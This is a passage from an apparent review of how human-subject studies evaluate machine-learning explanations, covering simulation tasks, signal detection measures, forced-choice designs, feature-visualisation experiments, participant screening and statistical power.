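In their pilot studies, other things also affected whether people could use the information. Participants struggled with three or more features, so the final version had only height and length. The wording of the instructions also mattered. An early version said that a positive importance score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, and they applied that rule instead of learning from the feedback. The researchers then cut the description to a minimum. The wording would not have changed a network's score, because a network isn't given the instructions.

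A low score isn't conclusive either, since the algorithm may have missed something. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave networks photographs of dogs with heatmaps and asked whether the classifier behind the heatmaps had been trained on wrong labels. The networks scored between 50% and 65%, while networks given the classifier's output instead of the heatmap scored over 95%. The researchers looked at the heatmaps and couldn't see how they would help, but a better network might still have found something useful in them. People also have knowledge that a newly trained network lacks, such as what a beagle looks like.

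SimEvals are therefore better for deciding what to test than for replacing the test. They also save little money when the participants are online workers, whom Chen and colleagues paid $2.50 each. The saving matters more when the participants are scarce, expensive experts.

### A trial with fraud analysts

Fraud analysts are experts of this kind. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with an earlier study of analysts who review online purchases. For each transaction, the analysts saw 112 features and a model's estimate of the probability of fraud. Some also saw the six features that most affected the estimate, according to LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter (the last two are methods for models built from decision trees). The analysts had to decide whether the transaction was fraudulent, not predict the model's output.

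The study measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. If perfect decisions would have earned $100,000 and the analysts' decisions earned $90,000, the loss is 10%. Lower figures are better:

| Information added to the transaction | Analysts | SimEvals |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 7.1% |
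| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 10.3% |

None of the explanations reliably helped the analysts or the algorithms. Martin and colleagues conclude that the SimEval results agreed with the human study, and that the researchers could have learned from them to look for better explanations.

This agreement is weak support, because it consists of two failures to find a difference. Each algorithm was tested on only 500 transactions, and the 90% confidence interval for the one without explanations ran from 4.7% to 12.7%. Two of the explanations could have contained useful information that a sample this small would miss. The averages also differ on the most important comparison, since the analysts lost least without any explanation, while the algorithms lost less with TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP. A more convincing trial would include at least one explanation that clearly helps analysts, to test whether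 SimEvals identifies it.

The algorithms weren't good models of individual decisions either. Martin and colleagues measured how well the algorithms' outputs separated the transactions that analysts called fraudulent from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The algorithms scored between 0.68 and 0.73, no better than the fraud model's own score. Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts may draw on outside knowledge and lack the time to examine every feature.

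When the researchers in the trial removed the transaction itself and kept only the model's score and the explanation, the loss hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) but rose with LIME (from 10.3% to 15.2%). Analysts might therefore be able to work from six well-chosen features instead of 112 and decide faster, though only an experiment with analysts could show whether they would. An explanation that saved time could be useful even if it didn't improve decisions.

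### From predicting the AI to making decisions with it

Simulation studies assume that people who predict a model well will also make better decisions with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They call prediction a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the task that matters.

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the explanation could reveal why, for example by listing bacon on a plate that had none.

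In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 other people made their own decision, and all of them saw the AI's recommendation except a small group who had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy overall | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy on its errors | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding for oneself: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
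| Deciding for oneself: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Neither explanation was clearly better in the prediction task. But when people made their own decisions, those who saw similar plates overruled the AI's mistakes 15 percentage points more often. A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have missed this difference, even though people most need help when the AI is wrong.

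People's preferences also reversed. In the prediction task, 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar plates. In the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, although it made them more likely to accept its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They think the reason is effort. Someone predicting the AI has to study the explanation, but someone making a decision can ignore it and accept the recommendation, which is tempting when the explanation takes work to read. A smaller study gives this some support. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them consider the explanations more carefully, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. But these were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, so thinking aloud may not have been the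 only cause.

The experiments are weaker evidence against simulation studies than the paper's title suggests. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either task. The prediction task also worked poorly. Participants could see how much fat each meal really contained, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. They averaged 64%. There was no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either explanation improved predictions. The result shows that one prediction task failed to reveal a difference that mattered for decisions, but a task with a proper baseline and more AI errors might have revealed it.

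Other evidence suggests that understanding a model does help people work with it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which teams of people and AI did better when the people understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. This is compatible with the results of Buçinca and colleagues, because knowing when an AI fails is useful to people who apply that knowledge, and a simulation study makes participants apply it in a way that a busy workplace doesn't.

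More recent work doesn't show that prediction tasks can safely replace other measures. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three kinds of heatmap using people's own ratings, objective tasks meant to capture understanding, and automatic scores. Which heatmap came out best depended on the measure. Baer and colleagues still defend measuring understanding directly, because understanding an AI is supposed to make people satisfied with it and able to rely on it appropriately. On that view, prediction tasks can help locate where an explanation fails. If people can't predict the model even with the explanation, any improvement in their decisions is unlikely to come from better understanding. If they can predict it but their decisions don't improve, the problem is how they use what they know.

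*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) starts from the decision instead. The researcher specifies what the person is uncertain about, what information she has, what she can do and how good or bad each result would be. The researcher can then estimate how much an explanation could improve the decision, including how much it adds to what people already know. The paper applied this method to two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. In one, people decided whether a text was deceptive, and all three explanations reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already picked up. According to the paper, researchers could have used the method to predict that those explanations wouldn't help. That claim is easier to make when the results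 are already known, but a researcher could test it cheaply by running a small group without explanations and publishing the prediction before recruiting anyone else.

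## What do methods borrowed from psychophysics add?

In any prediction task, participants' answers depend on both how well they can tell the cases apart and which answer they favour when unsure. Percentage accuracy mixes the two. Psychologists met this problem long ago in psychophysics, which measures how controlled changes in a stimulus change people's judgments. In a classic experiment, a person says after each of hundreds of trials whether they saw a faint light. Someone who always says "yes" never misses a light, even if they can't see any of them.

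Researchers who study explanations have borrowed several habits from this field. Participants go through many short trials, usually with a forced choice. The researchers vary the difficulty in steps and record response times. They also mix in catch trials, which have such an obvious answer that anyone who gets them wrong probably isn't paying attention. (Colin and colleagues call their own experiments psychophysics too.)

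### Better judgment or a readier "yes"?

Signal detection theory provides a way to measure people's ability separately from their preference for one answer. Suppose people predict whether the loan classifier approved each applicant. Saying "approve" is a hit if the classifier approved the applicant and a false alarm if it rejected them. The theory assumes that each application gives a person some amount of evidence for approval, and that they say "approve" when the evidence passes a threshold.

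*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual formulas:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for approved and rejected applicants, in standard deviations, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Someone with a negative *c* says "approve" on weak evidence, while someone with a positive *c* needs strong evidence.

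With 80% hits and 40% false alarms, the two *z* values are about 0.84 and −0.25. That gives a *d′* of about 1.10 and a *c* of about −0.29. If the classifier approved half of the applicants, accuracy is 70%, the average of 80% hits and 60% correct rejections.

Now suppose that people start out more cautious, and that an explanation with cheerful green bars makes them say "approve" more often:

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy if 50% were approved | Accuracy if 75% were approved |
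|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 | 70% | 65% |
| With explanation | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 70% | 75% |

People are no better at telling approved applicants from rejected ones. They still gain ten points on a test set where the classifier approved three quarters of the applicants, but they would lose ten if it had approved one quarter.

Balancing the outputs removes the effect here, but only because the two thresholds are equally far from the midpoint. Someone with the same *d′* who usually says "approve" might have 94% hits and 67% false alarms, and score 63% on a balanced set. Telling them that the classifier rejects more people than they expect could move them to 71% hits and 29% false alarms, which would raise their accuracy to 71% without changing *d′*.

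#### Two applications

In the experiment with barns and flagpoles, explanations may have helped people catch errors only by making them more suspicious. We can check this by treating "the classifier chose the true label" as the positive answer and calculating *d′* and *c*. People without explanations gave this answer for 85.3% of the correct outputs and 67.5% of the errors, so *d′* was about 0.60 and *c* about −0.75. With explanations, the figures were 78.9% and 56.0%, which gives a *d′* of 0.65 and a *c* of −0.48.

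By this calculation, the explanations mostly made people more inclined to expect an error and barely improved their ability to tell when one had occurred. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages, which can distort *d′*, and it could hide real improvement in some categories.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people had no help, while others received an AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone than with no AI, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation, an explanation and cues about uncertainty, so people in both groups accepted a theme on weaker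 evidence. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as the group without AI.

Benk and Miller's participants solved puzzles rather than predicting a model's output. Each did only ten puzzles after training, so a modest change in *d′* could have gone undetected. The experiment does show that help from an AI can change the errors people make without changing their overall score.

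#### Practical difficulties

The formula fails when a participant has a perfect hit rate, because *z*(100%) is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. Ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction limits how high *d′* can go on a short test. A person who makes no mistakes on ten approved and ten rejected applicants gets a *d′* of only about 3.4.

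The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item and follows a normal curve. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes a nonparametric measure of sensitivity and a separate index of bias for judging explanations in recommender systems.

None of these measures contains more information than the hit rate and false-alarm rate themselves, so researchers should publish both rates.

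### Making people choose between cases

Researchers can also deal with bias by changing the question. Asking participants to answer "approve" or "reject" for one application at a time is a forced choice, but they can still favour "approve". In psychophysics, a two-alternative forced choice would show them two applications, one approved and one rejected, and ask which is which. Participants can't call both approved, so a general preference for "approve" no longer affects the score.

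Participants may still favour the left-hand option. If the researcher randomises the positions, this habit lowers accuracy but gives neither output an advantage.

Seeing both cases also makes the task easier. Someone with a *d′* of 1.10 and no bias scores about 71% when judging one application at a time. The same person scores about 78% when judging two applications independently and picking the one with more evidence for approval. A study that uses pairs will therefore report higher accuracy than one that uses single items, even if the participants understand the model equally well.

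#### Four explanations at once

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure for comparing different kinds of visual explanations. Nearly 1,000 online workers took part in its experiments, which included judgments of single explanations and choices among several. In one task, participants saw a photograph with a single prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

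If we count accepting a correct prediction as a hit and accepting an incorrect one as a false alarm, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for AI recommendations, *d′* is about 0.15 and *c* is about −0.52. The low *d′* means that people could hardly tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and the negative *c* means that they leaned strongly towards answering "correct". Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and say that explanations engender trust. But every participant saw an explanation, so we can't tell whether explanations caused the leaning or people would have trusted the classifier anyway.

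In their main task, participants therefore saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. For two of the methods, participants also did a simulation task, in which they chose the prediction they thought the classifier had output. The researchers hid the class names so that people couldn't answer by recognising the bird. Without names or explanations, nothing would distinguish the four options, so the no-explanation baseline is 25% by construction.

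| Birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct class, classifier right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Chose the correct class, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Chose the classifier's output, classifier right | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Chose the classifier's output, classifier wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% |

When the classifier was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its output 53.6% of the time, more than twice the rate expected by chance. They may have done so without learning anything about how the classifier works, for example by picking the tidiest heatmap.

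The BagNet classifier adds up evidence from small patches of an image and outputs the class with the most evidence. Its heatmaps show that evidence in red, so they leak the output by design. Participants only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps to identify the output, yet they managed this only 30% of the time when the classifier was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the competing heatmaps looked too similar for people to tell apart.

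Fitting different explanations into one format has drawbacks. ProtoTree, which classifies an image through a series of decisions about whether parts of it resemble stored patches, has 511 decision points. Pilot participants found that overwhelming, so the researchers let participants make only the last two decisions. Accuracy was 33.8%, but this figure applies to a heavily shortened explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which offers a rival procedure, objects that HIVE departs from how such models classify because it sorts the stored patches by class and hides the scores the model gives them. It also considers HIVE's fine-grained ratings unreliable because people interpret vague scales differently.

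### Uncovering a face little by little

In psychophysics, researchers usually test people at many levels of difficulty, because two methods can look identical when the task is very easy or impossible. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) applied this approach to heatmaps.

Their 62 online workers looked at photographs of faces and chose "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know". The researchers showed only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest for a model that classifies emotions. They increased the share of pixels shown from 5% to 60% over ten levels, in steps that grew larger to follow the Weber-Fechner law, an old finding that perception tracks the logarithm of a stimulus. Each worker gave 300 answers, one for each combination of ten faces, three attribution methods and ten levels.

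The three methods were plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the model's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels) and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient). Guided backpropagation led to the most accurate labels and plain gradients to the least accurate, with the largest differences when about 15% of the pixels were visible. With 60% visible, everybody recognised the emotion whichever method had chosen the pixels, so a study that used only that level would have found no difference between the methods.

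Biessmann and Refiano also recorded how long people took to answer. People answered quickly when almost nothing was visible because they realized they couldn't tell the answer. They were slowest when around 15% was visible, then sped up again because they had already decided and kept clicking the same button. Response time is therefore of little use without a measure of accuracy.

Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same masked photographs to the model and measured how well it classified them. This resembles common automatic tests of attributions, which are based on the assumption that a good method keeps the pixels the model needs. The automatic test produced no clear ranking of the methods, and plain gradients sometimes came first. The researchers conclude that automatic scores don't represent what helps people.

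That conclusion is too strong for this model, which classified only 59% of the photographs correctly, when always answering "happiness" would have scored 61%. A test based on the accuracy of such a poor model is unlikely to rank anything. HIVE offers somewhat better support, since Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between people's answers and three automatic measures of how well a heatmap covers the object.

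Biessmann and Refiano's experiment also gives little evidence about whether participants understood the model. Participants had to name the emotion, not the model's output, and every condition used an attribution method, so none showed an equal number of randomly chosen pixels for comparison. A method that happened to keep the eyes and mouth would help people read a face even if the model ignored both.

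People shown guided backpropagation also copied more of the model's wrong answers. Biessmann and Refiano suggest that intuitive explanations encourage people to follow the model blindly. But these people also chose "I don't know" less often, and anyone who answers more often will give more right labels and more wrong ones. Reporting coverage, the share of items people answered, would help separate these possibilities.

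### Predicting a single unit

The largest experiments in this tradition concern parts of a network. An image classifier contains thousands of units, and each unit's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to an image. One unit might respond to feathers and another to stripes. Researchers often study a unit through feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images can look like tangles of eyes or fur.

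People in these experiments predict a unit's activation, not the model's output. Someone who knows that a unit responds to feathers doesn't know whether the model will label a photograph "ostrich" or "pillow". The scores are therefore not simulation accuracies in the sense used so far, but the lessons about design also apply to simulation studies.

#### Photographs as a baseline

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested whether these synthetic images help. On each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that activated a given unit more strongly. The photographs appeared beside reference images for the same unit, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either synthetic images or ordinary photographs, and some trials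 had no references.

The photographs were meant to be a simple baseline. The ten participants in the main comparison chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic references, and nearly four seconds faster on correct answers.

If the researchers had compared synthetic images only with a condition that had no reference images, they would have reported a gain of about 30 points and a success for feature visualisation. But photographs, a much simpler display, worked better, which raises doubts about whether the synthetic images were worth producing.

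One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test items are also photographs. If a unit responds to dogs, the references and the correct answer will both show dogs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That justifies testing on natural images, but it doesn't establish that participants who match one dog with another understand what the unit responds to.

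#### Changing the wrong answer

The difficulty of a forced choice depends on the distractor, the wrong option. Borowski and colleagues used photographs with the strongest and weakest activations to estimate the best performance people could achieve. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) made the two options much more alike by covering a different square in each of two copies of one strongly activating photograph. One square hid the part that affected the unit's activation most, and the other hid a part that affected it little. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

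| References | Two very different photographs | Two copies with different parts covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

With the harder distractor, the benefit of synthetic images fell from about 30 points to seven, and the advantage of photographs disappeared. The two experiments also differed in their participants and units, but the authors had replicated the earlier result for photographs with online workers, so the change of setting is unlikely to be the main reason.

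The baseline rose because people could answer sensibly without knowing the unit. A rule that picks the copy with the main object visible scored about 63%, and so did a rule that picks the copy whose covered patch had less contrast. With the references, people therefore scored only about four points higher than either rule. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only one to six points higher than the online workers.

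The harder task is also closer to what people want from an explanation. People can tell a dog from a mountain with only a vague idea of what the unit responds to, but the covered squares test whether they know which part of the dog matters. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reuses this task to test a newer kind of synthetic image, again with a control group that sees no visualisations.

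#### Nine models and 767 units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the easier task again to compare networks. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units in nine vision models. The models are all now several years old and range from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to predict. People did worse with synthetic images than with photographs for every model tested with both.

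For two of the models, they then made the options less extreme. Instead of using the photographs with the highest and lowest activations, they drew the options from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, with matching photographs from the low end. The references stayed the same. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, although the strong option still activated the unit more than 99 out of 100 images did. With synthetic images as references, accuracy fell almost to chance.

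The harder test would be unfair if the most extreme images activated a unit for a different reason from the rest. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which might indicate this, and found a single smooth peak. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a unit that responds to both feathers and fences could still produce a single smooth peak.

The 80% figure therefore describes how well people recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly. A unit responds far less strongly to most images, so the figure greatly overstates how well people can predict its typical behaviour. Researchers who use forced choice should report accuracy at several levels of difficulty, with a baseline for each, because harder pairs can change the baseline too.

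### Matching pictures or understanding a unit?

A simple program can also do the easy task. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a program that measured how similar each option looked to the references and picked the more similar one. It often reached the ceiling in their simulated version of the task, though it too did worse as the options became less extreme. On the human experiment's trials, it agreed fairly well with people's choices for units in early layers (up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less well for units in later layers.

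The program works without a theory of what the unit does. People may still form one, especially for later layers, where the program predicts their answers less well. But a correct choice on an easy trial doesn't show that they formed one. Borowski and colleagues write that participants' success often surprised them too, because they couldn't see what indicated the right answer.

Short trials encourage this kind of matching. In the experiment with covered squares, people took roughly four to nine seconds per answer. That is long enough to compare pictures but not to read a paragraph of reasoning or work out how a loan classifier weighs income against missed payments. A rapid test will understate the value of an explanation method that helps mainly after careful study.

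Signal detection measures don't require such quick decisions. Benk and Miller's participants averaged between 29 and 49 seconds per decision, depending on the kind of help they had. A simulation study of written rationales could likewise use *d′* and paired options with no time limit.

Confidence ratings give some further evidence about what people know. In the experiment with nine models, people who saw photographs were usually more accurate when they felt sure. With synthetic images, this was true for two models at most, so people generally couldn't tell when the images had helped them.

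### Who remains after the checks

Online workers are sometimes distracted or click at random, which lowers accuracy in every condition and makes real differences harder to find. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore admitted only people in six mainly English-speaking countries who had completed at least 2,000 earlier tasks with a 99% approval rate. They then rejected anyone who:

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials;
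- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions;
- got more than one of the five catch trials wrong;
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500;
- chose the same position on the screen in over 90% of trials.

Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 (57%) passed. Some of the rest failed only because technical problems had let people take part twice. The published accuracy therefore describes experienced, attentive workers who picked up the task quickly. It may be a good estimate of how well such people can use an explanation, but it probably overstates how well a random member of the public would do.

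Screening can also create a difference between conditions. Suppose an explanation is useless, and half of all participants predict a model's outputs with 80% accuracy and the other half with 60%. Without screening, every group averages 70%. If people given the explanation must first pass a practice test that only the better half can pass, and the control group has no such test, the explanation group will average 80% and the explanation will appear to add ten points.

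The experiment with covered squares had some of this risk. People with references had to repeat the practice trials until they got a whole block right, and the researchers excluded those who needed too many attempts. The group without references didn't have to pass, because its practice trials had no obvious answer. Some of the seven-point gap may therefore come from differences in who stayed in each group. The two researchers answered in every condition and got similar scores, which suggests that low-quality participants weren't the main reason for the small benefit, but we can't tell from those scores how large the bias was.

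It is safer to screen everyone on the same neutral task before assigning them to conditions. If some checks must come later, researchers can report how many people they excluded from each condition and repeat the analysis with everyone included. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published the rejected responses with the accepted ones, so others can see how much the checks changed the results.

Even careful workers differ from an explanation's intended users. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks, recommends testing people's predictions against a no-explanation baseline. It also warns that explanations clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in other subjects, and vice versa. On a picture-matching task, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between ten people familiar with such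 networks and 13 who were not. But matching pictures needs little expertise, so this result is no reason to expect that expertise would also make little difference when loan officers read attributions.

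## When does a null result show that explanations do not help?

In the visual question-answering study, none of the three explanations detectably helped people predict the model, and 18 of the 20 changes that Hase and Bansal reported could have been due to chance. A non-significant result only means that the data would not be surprising if the explanation had no effect, so we can't conclude from these results that explanations don't help. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of those that concluded there was no effect did so only because a result was not significant.

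Suppose attributions raise people's accuracy at predicting the loan classifier from 70% to 71%, and the difference is not significant. There are at least four possible reasons:

| Possible reason | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The attributions contain nothing useful for the task | An algorithm predicts the classifier no better with them than without them |
| People can't use what the attributions contain | The algorithm improves a lot but people don't |
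| The design leaves no room for a gain | People already score near the highest attainable accuracy, or the task is so hard that everyone is close to guessing |
| The study is too small | The confidence interval includes gains large enough to matter |

A null result can have more than one cause at once. *Explanations are a Means to an End* separates three quantities that a single null result doesn't distinguish: the best result any agent could get with the explanation, the part of that result that people don't already achieve unaided, and the explanation's actual effect on people. Suppose people score 71%. If an ideal predictor could reach 90% with the attributions, people are missing 19 points of possible improvement. If it could reach only 72%, they could have gained at most one point. The SimEvals of Chen and colleagues are one way to get the predictor's score.

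### Letting people experiment on the model

Participants in most simulation studies see only examples that someone else chose, which might be why they learn so little. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let people try their own. Their 173 online workers predicted whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label. The label and confidence updated as they typed. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so over 30 reviews each saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts.

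They were not allowed to change what the review said about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add a complaint about the staff.

Some groups also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier's output, but only on the 20 training reviews and only after making a prediction. After every two training reviews, participants saw a test review without highlights, so they had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

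The study used two classifiers. The first was a logistic regression, a linear classifier with a weight for each word, and its highlights showed the actual weights. The second was BERT, an older neural language model, and its highlights came from LIME, integrated gradients, or a linear "student" model trained to imitate BERT. A final group saw the student's highlights plus a list of the 20 words the student tied most strongly to each label. Control groups could edit reviews and watch the classifier respond, but saw no highlights. Each group had 25 people, except one that had 23.

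| | Simulation accuracy | Average drop in confidence, test reviews | Labels flipped, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: no explanation | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression: word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT: no explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT: LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
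| BERT: student's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT: student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

In Arora and colleagues' study, no explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy, even for the logistic regression. They consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because participants had much more access to the models and one model was linear.

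Participants had plenty of room to improve, but the task may have been too hard. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, while the classifiers were right 88% to 90% of the time. Someone who ignored the classifier and gave their own opinion would therefore match its prediction on roughly 58% of typical reviews. Six of the seven groups scored below that.

The simulation score also combines all 30 predictions, including the first, which participants made before seeing any highlights. If the explanations added nine points on the last ten reviews and nothing before that, the overall gain would be only three points.

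### When the outcome decides the verdict

Among the BERT explanations, the word list led to the lowest simulation accuracy, but it was by far the most helpful for editing reviews to lower the model's confidence. After adjusting for differences between sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate that the list increased the average drop in confidence by 14.3 points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). A researcher who had measured only simulation accuracy would have concluded that the list did not help.

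Arora and colleagues suggest that prediction is harder than editing because people have to combine many factors to predict a label, whereas a few associations are enough for an effective edit. Suppose the words in a review push the logistic regression towards "fake" by a total of 2.1 and towards "genuine" by 1.9, so it outputs "fake". A participant who remembers that "my" and "family" each add 0.3 towards "fake" can remove both and flip the label. But she couldn't have predicted the original label from those two words, because they account for only 0.6 of the 4.0 points of evidence.

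That makes editing a more sensitive measure, but of something different. Participants could do well by remembering words from the list, and about one edit in five used a listed word. Knowing these words is more useful for working out how a fraudster could evade the detector than for predicting which reviews it will reject.

The evidence that explanations improved editing of the logistic regression is weaker. The paper describes the three-point gain as significant at the 5% level, but the estimated gain in its regression analysis is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The share of labels that participants flipped barely changed.

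The edits also help explain why LIME failed. Participants didn't ignore its highlights, since 49% of the words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with about 20% expected from random edits. But changing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those highlighted by the other methods, so LIME's highlights were probably just less useful for this purpose.

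It is harder to tell why the word list didn't improve predictions. The student model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a large set of extra reviews, so its full set of weights contained most of the information needed to predict BERT's labels, but participants saw only 40 listed words and the highlights on 20 reviews. A program that predicted BERT's labels by counting listed words would show how accurate participants could have been using the list alone.

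### How many people does a study need?

A study's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study with 100 people would detect that preference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 people would detect it only about 30% of the time.

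To compare the average accuracy of two groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

*n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × SD² / gain²*

SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. For a one-tailed test at the 5% level, which tests for a difference in one direction only, *z₁* is 1.645. For 80% power, *z₂* is 0.842.

Baer and colleagues had no earlier data on how much scores would vary, so they assumed that any accuracy between 35% and 95% was equally likely. That gives a standard deviation of 0.173, or 17.3 points. With 50 people per group, they had 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points. The same formula gives the numbers for other gains:

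| Gain to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 37 |
| 8.6 points | 50 |
| 5 points | 148 |
| 3 points | 411 |

Detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many people. Detecting a five-point gain requires 148 people with a one-tailed test and about 188 with a two-tailed test, which can also detect harm.

These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation. In the study by Baer and colleagues, scores in the group with fully correct heatmaps varied more than expected, with a standard deviation of 0.237. The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness therefore had 80% power only for differences of about 10 points or more. The observed difference was 6.6 points, and the result was inconclusive.

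Researchers rarely report a power analysis. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies of explanations. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 did not report one. Without a power analysis, readers can't tell whether a null result was likely even if the explanations helped.

The power calculation has to use a gain that would matter, chosen in advance. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect. That method always makes a non-significant study appear to have had low power, so it adds no information beyond the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect.

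### Why 1,000 responses can be worth 350

If 50 people each predict 20 outputs, the study has 1,000 responses. Responses from the same person are not independent, because someone who does well on the first ten items will probably do well on the next ten. The 1,000 responses therefore carry less information than one response each from 1,000 people.

If average accuracy is 70% and the standard deviation between people's scores is 17.3 points, the group's average has a standard error of 2.4 points. Treating all 1,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points. The responses carry about as much information as 350 independent ones, and an analysis that ignores this will find too many significant differences.

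Doubling the test to 40 items would reduce the number of people needed to detect a five-point gain from 148 per group to about 125. No test, however long, could reduce it below about 100 per group, because people differ in their actual ability at the task.

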